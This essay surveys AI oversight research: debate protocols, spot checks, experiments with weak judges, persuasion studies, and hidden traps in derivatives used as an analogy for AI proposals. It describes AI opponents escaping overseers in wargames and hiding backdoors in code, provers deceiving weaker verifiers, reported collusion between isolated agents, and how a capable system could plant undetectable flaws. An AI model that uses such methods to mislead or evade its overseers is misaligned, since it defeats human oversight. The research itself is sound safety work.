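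Debate also requires facts that the judge can eventually see. Irving and colleagues write that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. If the water system had deleted some of the complaints, Bob could say so, but he might have nothing to show the panel.

### Letting an honest debater win at reasonable cost

In the counting dispute, Bob has to know the true count for every range. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes with up to 200 binary digits takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than any real AI system could carry out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this by designing doubly-efficient debate. It covers fewer questions, but an honest debater needs only polynomial computing time to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

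In the simplest version, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The argument can be far too long for anyone to read, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with its length. But a person must be able to check each step, so that in principle people could verify the whole argument with enough time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version for steps that people judge differently. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn and asks for a review that leaves out studies with clear flaws. Alice leaves out one study and says that three quarters of people would find it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find it clearly flawed is close enough to three quarters.

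The debate then has to continue from one particular answer, "flawed" or "not flawed", and a dishonest Alice would want to choose it. To prevent this, she and Bob each supply a random number without seeing the other's, and the combined number determines the answer. Irving and colleagues had noticed that a liar could pick the chance events in a simulation so that every step looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely, and they had left this problem open.

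Even a fixed number of human judgements can be enormous. Suppose a one-point error in the percentages for individual steps can change the probability of the final answer by at most one point. The judge then has to test Alice's claim about the raters to within 1/600, and the formula in the paper requires about 20 million answers to a single question. The city would do better to have the panel read all one million complaints. Proofs of this kind often use much larger numbers than necessary, though, so a more careful analysis could probably reduce the 20 million.

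### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out every step can also be too much work. For a large program, it would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. In the original form of debate, Alice can leave most of her argument unstated and expand only the parts that Bob disputes. But that lets her use an argument whose flaw Bob can't find. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers.

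You can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If an odd number *n* is prime, then 2 to the power *n* − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*. For 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that it equals 7 × 13. A computer can run a refined version of this test on the product of two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors.

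Suppose Alice falsely claims that such a product is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Both debaters have run the test, so they know that one claim is false, but not which one. Bob has to guess which range to dispute. If he guesses wrong, the rest of the debate is about a true claim and Alice wins. The judge could run the test too, but there may be no such shortcut for a long argument about, say, whether a reservoir is safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

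In their solution, prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. She gains an amount equal to his error if she is right and loses that amount if she is wrong.

With the ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but Alice's overall claim has no chance. Suppose she picks one range and says that 90% is too low, and the judge can then settle whether it contains a factor. Nine times out of ten, the claim about that range is true and she gains 0.1. One time out of ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

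0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice can't exploit a flaw that she can't locate. If she could locate it, she could pick that range and correctly say that 90% was too high. Bob therefore has to know roughly as much as she does, so the theorem gives him more computing power than Alice. The extra power grows roughly as 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of parts she splits each claim into. That is 64 for two parts and over a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but developers would have to hope that training found it. They couldn't build it by following the proof, because the construction uses the true answers at every step.

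An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρ* × *ε* chance of being wrong. Suppose that 40 out of 60 studies found that a drug works. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If ten of them, chosen at random, were wrong, each of the 40 would have a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the majority would certainly disappear, so *ρ* is 4. A mathematical proof with 60 steps fails if even one step is wrong. If one step, chosen at random, were wrong, each step would have only a 1/60 chance of being wrong but the proof would certainly fail, so *ρ* is 60.

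The proof's large *ρ* hurts an honest Alice. A dishonest Bob could say that one of her 60 steps was wrong and that he didn't know which. His probability for each step would be off by only 1/60, so she would gain almost nothing by correcting him. The protocol can't distinguish her correct proof from one with a real flaw that nobody can find, and it rejects both. The number of debates needed before training has much effect also grows roughly as *ρ* to the power of the number of rounds. Three rounds would take roughly 64 debates for the drug studies and 216,000 for the proof.

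Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. In the first version of their paper, an error in the definition of stability made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

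This protocol solves the problem of hidden flaws for a city facing a more capable AI system, but the city still has to find an estimator to act as Bob. The estimator has to be about as capable as the system it checks, and the city has to be able to rely on it to try to win.

### Spot checks without an honest AI

At the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Chen and colleagues presented a method that doesn't need a second AI system. It requires the computation to be robust, meaning the result stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. A liar can then prove a false result only by giving more wrong answers than that, so random checks can find them.

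Suppose that only 85% of the water system's replies were fair. To claim 90%, it has to misreport the panel's verdict on at least 5% of the complaints. If the panel judges 90 complaints chosen at random, the chance that it misses every false answer is

(1 − 0.05)⁹⁰ ≈ 0.01.

The number of checks depends on the share of answers that must be false:

| Share of answers that must be false | Checks for a 1% chance of missing them all | Checks for a one-in-a-trillion chance |
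|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13 | 78 |
| 5% | 90 | 539 |
| 1% | 459 | 2,750 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 27,618 |

The system has to commit to a verdict on every reply before it learns which replies the panel will check. The panel can then catch it by finding a single false verdict, so this method needs fewer human judgements than an ordinary poll. In a poll, the panel would have to judge about 930 random replies to tell a rate of 85% from 90% with a 1% risk of error either way.

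The method gets weaker as the true result approaches the limit. If 89.5% of the replies were fair, the system could appear to meet a 90% limit by misreporting only 0.5% of the verdicts, and 90 checks would have about a 36% chance of catching a false one. The method can't reliably enforce a promise that every reply will be fair, because one false verdict can hide the only breach.

Even the legal contract that Chen and colleagues use as an example may not be robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who also use it, mention companies and governments that lost millions because of a misplaced comma. If one comma can ruin the contract, checking 90 random passages offers little protection.

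Human inconsistency causes a different problem. The protocol assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and it rejects the claim after a single mismatch. An honest system therefore has to predict the panel's verdict correctly in every check. If the panel departed from its usual verdict in 1% of cases, an honest system would pass 90 checks only about 40% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority view, which would make the verdicts more consistent. The city could also tolerate a few mismatches. Either way, it would need more judgements than the table shows.

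Many computations are more complicated than a count. In an investigation, for example, the panel's verdict on one document might determine which document it reads next. One wrong answer near the start could change every later step, so the investigation is robust only if its conclusion would still be the same. The verifier also needs to know that the prover combined the answers correctly. Of the protocols that Chen and colleagues offer for robust computations, the one that requires the least work makes the prover commit to its answers with a hash, so it has only computational soundness. Their protocols with statistical soundness require much more work from the verifier.

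They also have a method for computations that aren't robust, if the oracle behaves like a polynomial of low degree. The verifier then needs to query the oracle only once, at a random point, much as in the last step of sum-check. A database can be converted into such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to do the same for a panel of residents.

### Resetting the prover

Guan and colleagues also require the computation to be robust, but they keep statistical soundness by using rewinding instead of a hash. The AI model works out all its answers without sending them. The verifier then asks for one answer at a time and resets the model after each, so the model can't adjust an answer to fit the other questions.

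They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The oracle was a small image classifier that was given only six pixels of a digit at a time, like the judge in an experiment from the original debate paper. The computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of the same image and took a majority vote. The researchers varied the number of views from 256 to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) and set the chance of accepting a false result at 2⁻⁴⁰. The verifier called the classifier a median of about 76 times, which hardly changed as the computation grew. With 67 million views, the verifier took 12% of the time needed to run the whole computation, while the prover took about 60 times as long as running it.

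The verifier needed only 76 checks because the votes were lopsided. If 76 checks have a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of missing every false answer, about 30% of the answers must be false. If 5% were false, the verifier would have needed about 540 checks for the same chance. The classifier also always gives the same answer for the same pixels, so the experiment didn't test what happens when judges are inconsistent.

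Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the prover in their setting is "not an external party", because the verifier has to control the machine the prover runs on. An independent party to an agreement would have strong reasons to refuse that control, because anyone who can save and restore its state can also copy it or question it repeatedly without its knowledge. Humans with that much power over an AI system would also have little need for an agreement with it.

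The city may be able to do without rewinding, because sixty-seven million yes-or-no answers take only about 8 megabytes. The water system could hand over all its answers before the panel picked any to check, and the city's own computer could combine them and confirm the result. The panel would then judge a random sample. This method has statistical soundness, needs no hash, and leaves the AI system in control of its own machine. It stops being practical when combining the answers takes more computing power than the city has.

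### Tasks that humans cannot describe

All of these methods start with a description of the task that specifies which questions to ask the oracle and how to combine the answers. Such a description is easy to write for the complaints, since we only need to ask whether each reply was fair and count the answers, but nobody has one for "act in the city's interest".

Doubly-efficient debate partly solves this. The researcher who asks about caffeine doesn't have to know how to review the evidence, because Alice can propose a plan and justify each part of it, and Bob can challenge both the plan and its execution. The judge may not need to understand every word. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. If both debaters accept that left adjoints are unique and that a certain object is a left adjoint of another, the judge can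 conclude that the object is unique without knowing what a left adjoint is.

But this works only if the argument reaches steps that a person can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that very powerful AI systems may reach some conclusions through reasoning that can't be written out at a manageable length in a form people could check. Their 2023 paper leaves open how to verify such conclusions without giving liars an advantage. Irving and colleagues had a similar worry about ways of reasoning that people don't yet understand, because a debater would first have to convince the judge that the reasoning was sound.

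Suppose the water system recognises a pattern in the rainfall that it can't explain in terms the panel could follow, and so advises the city to double its reserves. A rival system would have no step to dispute, and the panel would have no set of answers to sample. The city could check the system's past forecasts, if it has made enough of them, or wait to see whether the drought comes, though by then it would be too late to fill the reservoirs.

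## How well do weaker judges do against stronger models in experiments?

The theorems about debate assume skilled debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. To find out how often real judges get the answer right, researchers ask weaker AI models, and occasionally people, to judge or question stronger models on tasks whose answers the researchers know. For any term of an agreement that a machine can't test, the results suggest how high *d*, the probability that a breach is detected, could be.

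### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success depends on the capability gap. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the opponent's rating is *D* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer should win with probability

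1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

An overseer wins 50% of its games against an equal opponent, 24% when it is rated 200 points lower, and 9% when it is rated 400 points lower.

Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They had the models play each other and gave each model two ratings for each game, as overseer and as opponent. They expected these ratings to stay flat until a model could play at all, then rise with general capability, and level off once the model had mastered the game. This pattern appeared in a simple counting game, in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a running total and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, so a model that knows this trick gains nothing from being more capable. A widening capability gap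 would therefore not hurt an overseer that had already mastered such a game.

The researchers also studied chains of overseers, which they call nested scalable oversight. A trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one. If it succeeds, people trust the stronger system too and use it to oversee the next. The chain works only if every link does. Suppose that a game favours overseers by 300 points, that ratings in the game rise point for point with general ratings, and that the last system is 600 points ahead of the first overseer. The formula then gives:

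| Number of links | General gap at each link | Chance that one link holds | Chance that the whole chain holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 300 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 200 | 64% | 26% |
| 4 | 150 | 70% | 24% |

With more links, each overseer faces a smaller gap, but the chain has more places to fail. Engels and colleagues worked out the best number of links for four games that resemble real oversight, and how often the whole chain would succeed at a gap of 400 general points:

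| Game | What the overseer has to do | As models become more capable | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | Judges improve; debaters' ratings stay flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other villagers to identify the one hidden killer | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice that an opponent has hidden a flaw in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
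| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | Overseers improve; opponents' ratings stay mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Random players almost never win the other three games. In those games, overseers fail at least 86% of the time, and their success rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

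If the city's overseer detected 13.5% of breaches, the penalty would have to be about 7.5 times the gain to deter them. But in the wargame, the system escapes if the overseer loses, and the city may then have no way to penalise the system.

All four figures are predictions from curves that the researchers fitted to single games. Nobody ran a chain, and in a real one a failure at one link could make failures at later links more likely. The opponents also deceived only because they were told to. In the code game, the more capable models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked but no better at hiding it, and people would often have found these backdoors obvious. Real oversight could therefore be easier or harder than predicted.

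### Does a second AI system help the judge?

Earlier experiments tested whether a judge does better after hearing two opposing models than after hearing one. Khan and colleagues (2024) mainly used a reading test in which the debaters had the text and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Debate helped, but the judge's disadvantage came from not seeing the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in areas such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was usually less capable.

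The experiments used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. For comparison, some judges heard a single adviser, which had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges did better with debate than with this adviser on every type of task, but an adviser that is wrong half the time sets a low standard.

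Debate improved less reliably on a judge working alone. When judges couldn't see the text, debate helped all except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though letting them read the text helped more. When judges had all the information, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debaters no more capable than itself, also did worse. Debate gave judges information they lacked but didn't reliably make up for weaker reasoning.

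Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Its choice was right 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task, and the judge found right and wrong choices about equally convincing. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones. A city using debate would probably catch more false claims, but it would also accuse an honest system more often.

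*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps explain the mixed results. It covers five pairings of stronger debaters with weaker judges, on code and logic problems that a program can check. In each debate, one model proposes a solution and another criticises it. Debate worked better than a single adviser in the three pairings that involved the most capable models. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. In the other two, debate made no difference, and the judges did much less checking of their own after seeing a critique. A single critique, with no further argument, gave most of the benefit.

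Some judges may do better if the two models cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two advisers resolve their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. With a second pair of advisers, the judges' ability made no significant difference. A weak judge may find a consensus easier to follow than a debate, but the consensus is unreliable if both advisers want to deceive the judge, so the city would have to know that at least one of them was honest.

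Most of these experiments use AI models as stand-ins for human judges, which may be misleading. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares the two directly. The researchers used the same debater throughout and varied the judges to create the capability gap. They also measured how much each judge knew about the topic beforehand, to tell whether a debate had changed a mistaken belief. People corrected their mistakes but the weaker models didn't, so tests with model judges may underestimate how much debate would help a panel of residents.

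### Training a model to ask better questions

The models in those experiments argued and judged without special training for the task. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) instead trained provers and verifiers together over several rounds, rewarding a helpful prover for convincing the verifier of correct solutions. Hammond and Adam-Day report that the helpful prover became more accurate during training and the verifier became harder to fool. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that people with little time also found the solutions easier to check.

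Hammond and Adam-Day ran experiments with small neural networks and with language models. In the small-network experiment, a verifier had to say whether two graphs of about ten points were isomorphic. They controlled the verifier's ability by changing the number of layers in its network. Some verifiers that could not do the task alone learned to do it by questioning a prover. A verifier could pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for a matching point in the other, which resembles the questions in a classical interactive proof.

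In the second experiment, GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. The verifier had to decide whether a Python program did what its description required. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The researchers trained both models for eight rounds, using conversations in which the verifier had decided correctly. The two best methods raised accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone.

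Some of that gain may come from how the lone verifier was trained. When the researchers replaced some of its guesses with the right answers during training, it improved a lot, while the accuracy of the methods with provers changed little. Hammond and Adam-Day also warn that the methods with provers train a powerful prover to mislead a weaker verifier at least some of the time. A laboratory that used these methods to build better verifiers could also end up with models that are more skilled at deception.

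### Recognising errors before the verifier tires

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had models question each other without extra training. The prover gives an answer and three to five claims that support it. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the claim it finds most doubtful. If it hasn't accepted after twelve turns, the answer counts as rejected.

The researchers tried this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on 513 questions from a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. Their second paper, by Zhang and colleagues, gives the number of first answers that the verifier accepted and the prover never changed:

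| Test | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

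On the harder test, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though the difference could be chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it half understood and accepted those it couldn't assess at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at recognising right answers but still accepted more than a third of the wrong ones. The exact rates need some caution, because on GPQA Diamond 84% of the answers Haiku accepted were right in the first paper and 94% in the second.

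Zhang and colleagues also tested deliberate deception. They gave Sonnet the right answer to each GPQA question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs (9%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

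Haiku had accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes, so it did better against the lies. This is probably because Sonnet makes honest mistakes mostly on hard questions, which are also hard for Haiku to check, whereas it had to lie about easy questions too. A party to an agreement could instead save its lies for questions that the verifier doesn't understand.

Questioning can work only if the verifier is able to confirm good answers and recognise errors before it tires. The three researchers call this the Effective Verifier condition, and Zhang and colleagues express it mathematically for a human verifier. Let *q* be the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let *c* be the chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most

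1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Each further check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but also gives the person another chance to mistakenly reject a true one. In one of the paper's examples, a check that the person carries out correctly exposes a false claim 80% of the time. The person has a 98.5% chance of carrying out the first check correctly, and this falls by 0.1 percentage points with each further check as they tire. The aim is to accept a false claim at most 10% of the time and reject a true one at most 20% of the time. One check isn't enough, but two reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to 4.5%. Eleven checks still meet both targets, but a twelfth would lower the chance of accepting a true claim to 78%, below the required 80%.

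For some claims, no number of checks is enough. For example, an AI system might produce a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organiser checks one requirement at random in each round. If only one requirement fails, each round has a 1% chance of selecting it. With *c* at 90%, the organiser would need 332 passed checks to keep the risk of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%, and would probably make a mistake long before finishing. Checking all 100 requirements once would be less work.

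Zhang and colleagues prove that their limit on false acceptance holds whatever strategy the prover uses, as long as *q* and *c* are right. They did not test any people, so nobody knows what *c* would be in practice. An average from ordinary users wouldn't settle it either, because *c* has to allow for a capable prover, which could give accurate evidence in a form that makes the check harder to carry out.

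### When the judge can be persuaded

AI systems are already very good at influencing people in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), written by a team that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The AI systems competed with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. They were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

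Persuading someone to donate is different from convincing them that a faulty schedule is sound, but similar problems arise when people check facts. Zhang and colleagues cite two examples. Si and colleagues (2024) found that explanations from language models made people faster at fact-checking but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. In experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023), many human judges went wrong because a single adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

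The persuasion experiments also suggest a partial defence. The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system that was limited to human writing speed and message length. The city could impose the same limits on anything the water system sends to the panel, though the panel would still face a persuader as good as a coached expert. The city might lose little by imposing them, since Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

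A second system that argues against the first should protect the panel better, unless the two cooperate. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated on a large scale in July, so anyone who relies on keeping the systems separate has to test that separation repeatedly.

### Error rates that depend on the gap

The success rates in these experiments apply only to the models and tasks tested, and most would probably change if the stronger model improved and the judge stayed the same. Statistical soundness, like that of the graph protocol, doesn't depend on how capable the stronger model is.

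Repetition also helps much more in that protocol, because each round uses a new coin toss. By contrast, if Haiku accepts a wrong answer because it doesn't know the chemistry, it will probably make the same mistake when asked again. Forty judges are better than one only if they make different mistakes. Copies of one model usually make the same mistakes, and so do people who have all read the same persuasive argument.

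The random checks in Zhang and colleagues' method have some of the strength of a statistical proof. If the organiser has a complete list of requirements, the prover's capability doesn't affect the chance of drawing a faulty one, though it might affect the chance that the organiser recognises the fault. Software can do mechanical checks, as Lean's kernel does for proofs.

When a person has to judge, the city can limit the water system's influence by sampling the complaints itself and having the panel read them in the city's own records, without commentary from the system. But the system wrote the replies the panel is judging, and if it understands people well, it could write unfair replies that sound fair.

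## Can the stronger party hide a trap in what it proposes?

The party that drafts a proposal decides what the other side has to check, and planting a flaw may be much easier than spotting one. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but someone who sees only the product has to search for the factors. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a contract that contains a 1,000-digit number and pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of that number's factors. A seller who made the number by multiplying two factors can estimate what the contract is worth, but even the most sophisticated bank would have no idea.

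A sensible buyer would refuse to sign anything so odd. Factoring also may not stay hard, because quantum computers could factor such numbers. Thezvi's *AI #197* reports that American security agencies and eight large technology companies have urged a rapid move to encryption that would withstand quantum computers. But the main result of Arora and colleagues doesn't depend on factoring, and its trap has no odd-looking part.

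### Hiding bad loans among good ones

The trap is a version of what economists call the lemons problem. A shorter article, also called *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, explains it with used cars. A working car is worth $1,000, but one car in five is a worthless "lemon" that looks fine. Buyers who can't tell the difference will pay at most $800. Sellers who know that their cars work may then refuse to sell, which leaves only the lemons.

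Banks that sell loans face the same distrust, because they know more than buyers about which borrowers will default. A bank can reduce this distrust by pooling many loans and selling a derivative, a contract whose payout depends on other assets. If the derivative pays in full unless unusually many of the loans default, a few bad loans make little difference.

In the researchers' model, a seller has many groups of loans. One group might be loans to people with similar credit scores in one region. Each loan in a good group defaults with probability 1/2, while every loan in a bad group defaults. Buyers know roughly how many groups are bad, but only the seller knows which ones. The seller packages the loans into derivatives, each containing loans from many groups.

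Suppose a derivative contains 900 loans and pays a fixed sum unless more than 495 of them default. If all the loans come from good groups, about 450 will default, with a standard deviation of 15, so the derivative fails about once in 800 times. If 180 of the loans are bad, about 540 will default, and the derivative fails more than 99.9% of the time. The seller can therefore ruin the derivative by using bad loans for a fifth of the pool. In larger pools a smaller share is enough, because chance variation grows only with the square root of the pool's size. With 90,000 loans and a threshold set the same way, 1,800 bad loans (2%) would be enough.

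Suppose the seller has 1,000 such derivatives and 9,000 of the loans (1%) are bad. If it spreads the bad loans at random, about three derivatives will fail. If it packs the bad loans into 50 derivatives, about 51 will fail. Buyers who paid for random pooling lose far more than they expected, and the seller can blame bad luck.

The buyers can draw the portfolio as two rows of dots, one for the derivatives and one for the groups, with a line wherever a derivative contains a loan from a group. Honest random pooling places the lines at random. In a rigged portfolio, some derivatives have more lines to some groups than random pooling would produce. The buyers would have to look for this clump, which computer scientists call a planted dense subgraph.

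With 12 groups, four of them bad, a buyer could check all 495 sets of four groups for any with too many lines to a few derivatives. With 1,000 groups, 100 of them bad, there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ sets of 100 to check.

Buyers have better methods than trying every set. If the 1,000 derivatives draw on 18,000 groups of 50 loans, two unrigged derivatives share about 45 groups. The 50 rigged derivatives each contain a loan from each of the 180 bad groups, so any two share at least 180. A program that compared every pair of derivatives would find the trap in seconds.

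To avoid this, the seller needs a larger market with more bad groups, and must use only some of those groups in each rigged derivative. Chance variation then hides the extra overlap. Arora and colleagues calculated how large a trap could be before someone could detect it by comparing pairs, counting small loops of lines or using more advanced methods.

### What the trap costs

Their loss estimates describe how losses grow in large markets, and leave out constant factors. Take a market with 16 groups of loans for every derivative and 10,000 loans in each derivative. The table shows the loss from bad loans as a multiple of what buyers would lose if they bought the loans directly:

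| Type of derivative | Honest random pooling | Hidden trap |
|---|---|---|
| Pays all or nothing | 0.16 | 4 |
| Pays less as defaults rise above the threshold | 0.0016 | 0.04 |

Pooling loans protects buyers when the seller is honest, but a trap in an all-or-nothing derivative leaves them four times worse off than if they had bought the loans directly. A trap does much less damage when the payout falls gradually, because a few extra defaults then reduce it only slightly. It does the most damage in an all-or-nothing derivative built from other all-or-nothing derivatives, where it raises the expected loss from almost nothing to nearly the entire payout.

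These figures don't show that any bank has used such a trap. They also leave out constants that, at realistic sizes, could make a trap less profitable or easier to find. Arora and colleagues note that their theory would be hard to test on past trades because there is no public record of who sold what.

An honest seller loses money too, because buyers who can't rule out a trap will assume there is one. In one of the paper's examples, a seller needs cash and values a dollar's worth of loans at only 90 cents. Its portfolio is worth 90, so it would gain 9 by selling everything at full value. If buyers had unlimited computing power, distrust would cost it 2.34 of that gain. With real buyers, whose computing power is limited, it loses 8.54, more than the 6.23 it would lose by selling the loans without derivatives. These numbers depend on how much damage the researchers assume a trap could do. An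 honest AI system could likewise offer a sound plan that nobody accepts because they can't rule out a trap.

The seller can't easily prove that it set no trap. A list of the rigged derivatives and bad groups would be a short certificate that a trap exists, but nobody knows of a short certificate that there is none. An interactive proof could show in principle that there is no trap, but the known methods would require the honest seller to do an infeasible amount of computation.

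Buyers may not be able to find the trap even after seeing which loans default. If every loan in the bad groups defaults, buyers can easily identify those groups afterwards. But if default rates range from 20% to 80% in good groups and from 50% to 80% in bad ones, half of the good groups look just like bad ones. Arora and colleagues think it plausible that buyers could then lose money and still be unable to find the trap.

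### Does the hardness assumption still stand?

All this depends on the densest subgraph assumption. Under this assumption, for certain sizes of portfolio and trap, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably do better than guessing at telling a random pattern of lines from one with a planted clump. The assumption is more specialised than P ≠ NP, which could be true even if only rare, contrived cases were hard, whereas a seller needs typical traps to be hard to find. Arora and colleagues adopted almost the strongest version that known algorithms allowed, and warned that better algorithms would reduce their loss estimates.

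The assumption is unproven but still appears to hold. Researchers have tested related problems against low-degree polynomials, a large family of tests that combine information from only a few lines at a time. *Detection of Dense Subhypergraphs by Low-Degree Polynomials* (2023) reports that, for small planted subgraphs, these tests stop working at the same point as the best known algorithm. A closely related problem is finding a planted clique, a set of points all joined to one another. *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* notes that a polynomial-time algorithm can find cliques of about √*n* points in a random graph of *n* points, but that decades of research have produced no such algorithm for much smaller cliques. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) still deals with cliques of around √*n* points.

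This evidence has become somewhat weaker. Many researchers had hoped that when low-degree tests fail, every efficient algorithm fails too, at least on data with a little added random noise. *The quasi polynomial low degree conjecture is false* disproves a general version of this. Chen and Li (2026), in *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection*, describe a second counterexample, for graphs. They also list planted dense subgraphs among the problems where low-degree tests have correctly predicted what the best known algorithms can do, so the counterexamples don't disprove this assumption.

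The reported refutation of the exponential time hypothesis doesn't break it either, because the new 3-SAT algorithm still takes longer than polynomial time. The refutation does show that an assumption can fail after researchers have relied on it for decades. A similar failure here would help the weaker party, because buyers could check for traps if someone published a fast way to find dense subgraphs.

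### Contracts, programs and designs

The AI system that runs a city's water supply could set the same kind of trap with pumps. Suppose it has learned from vibration data which batches will fail early, and the city asks it to distribute 100,000 replacement pumps. Every district can cope with the usual number of failures. The system could give a few districts slightly too many pumps from bad batches, and an engineer checking any single assignment would find nothing wrong.

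A long contract could contain clauses that are each fair but together favour the party that drafted them. A program could work correctly on every input except one that only its author knows. Cryptographers have proved comparable results for flaws hidden in trained models. Nobody has proved that traps in ordinary contracts and designs are as hard to find as planted dense subgraphs, so for those the comparison is only an analogy. But the seller of loans could hide a trap without being cleverer than the buyers, because it knew which loans were bad. A more capable AI system would probably know many things that the humans checking its work did not.

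The city can prevent the trap with the pumps by not letting the system choose where each one goes. It can fix the list of pumps, draw lots in public to assign their locations, and check that the system followed the draw. Arora and colleagues suggest something similar for derivatives, with a trusted public authority supplying the random choices. They concede that sellers often have to meet other constraints when they build a portfolio, so less of it can be chosen at random.

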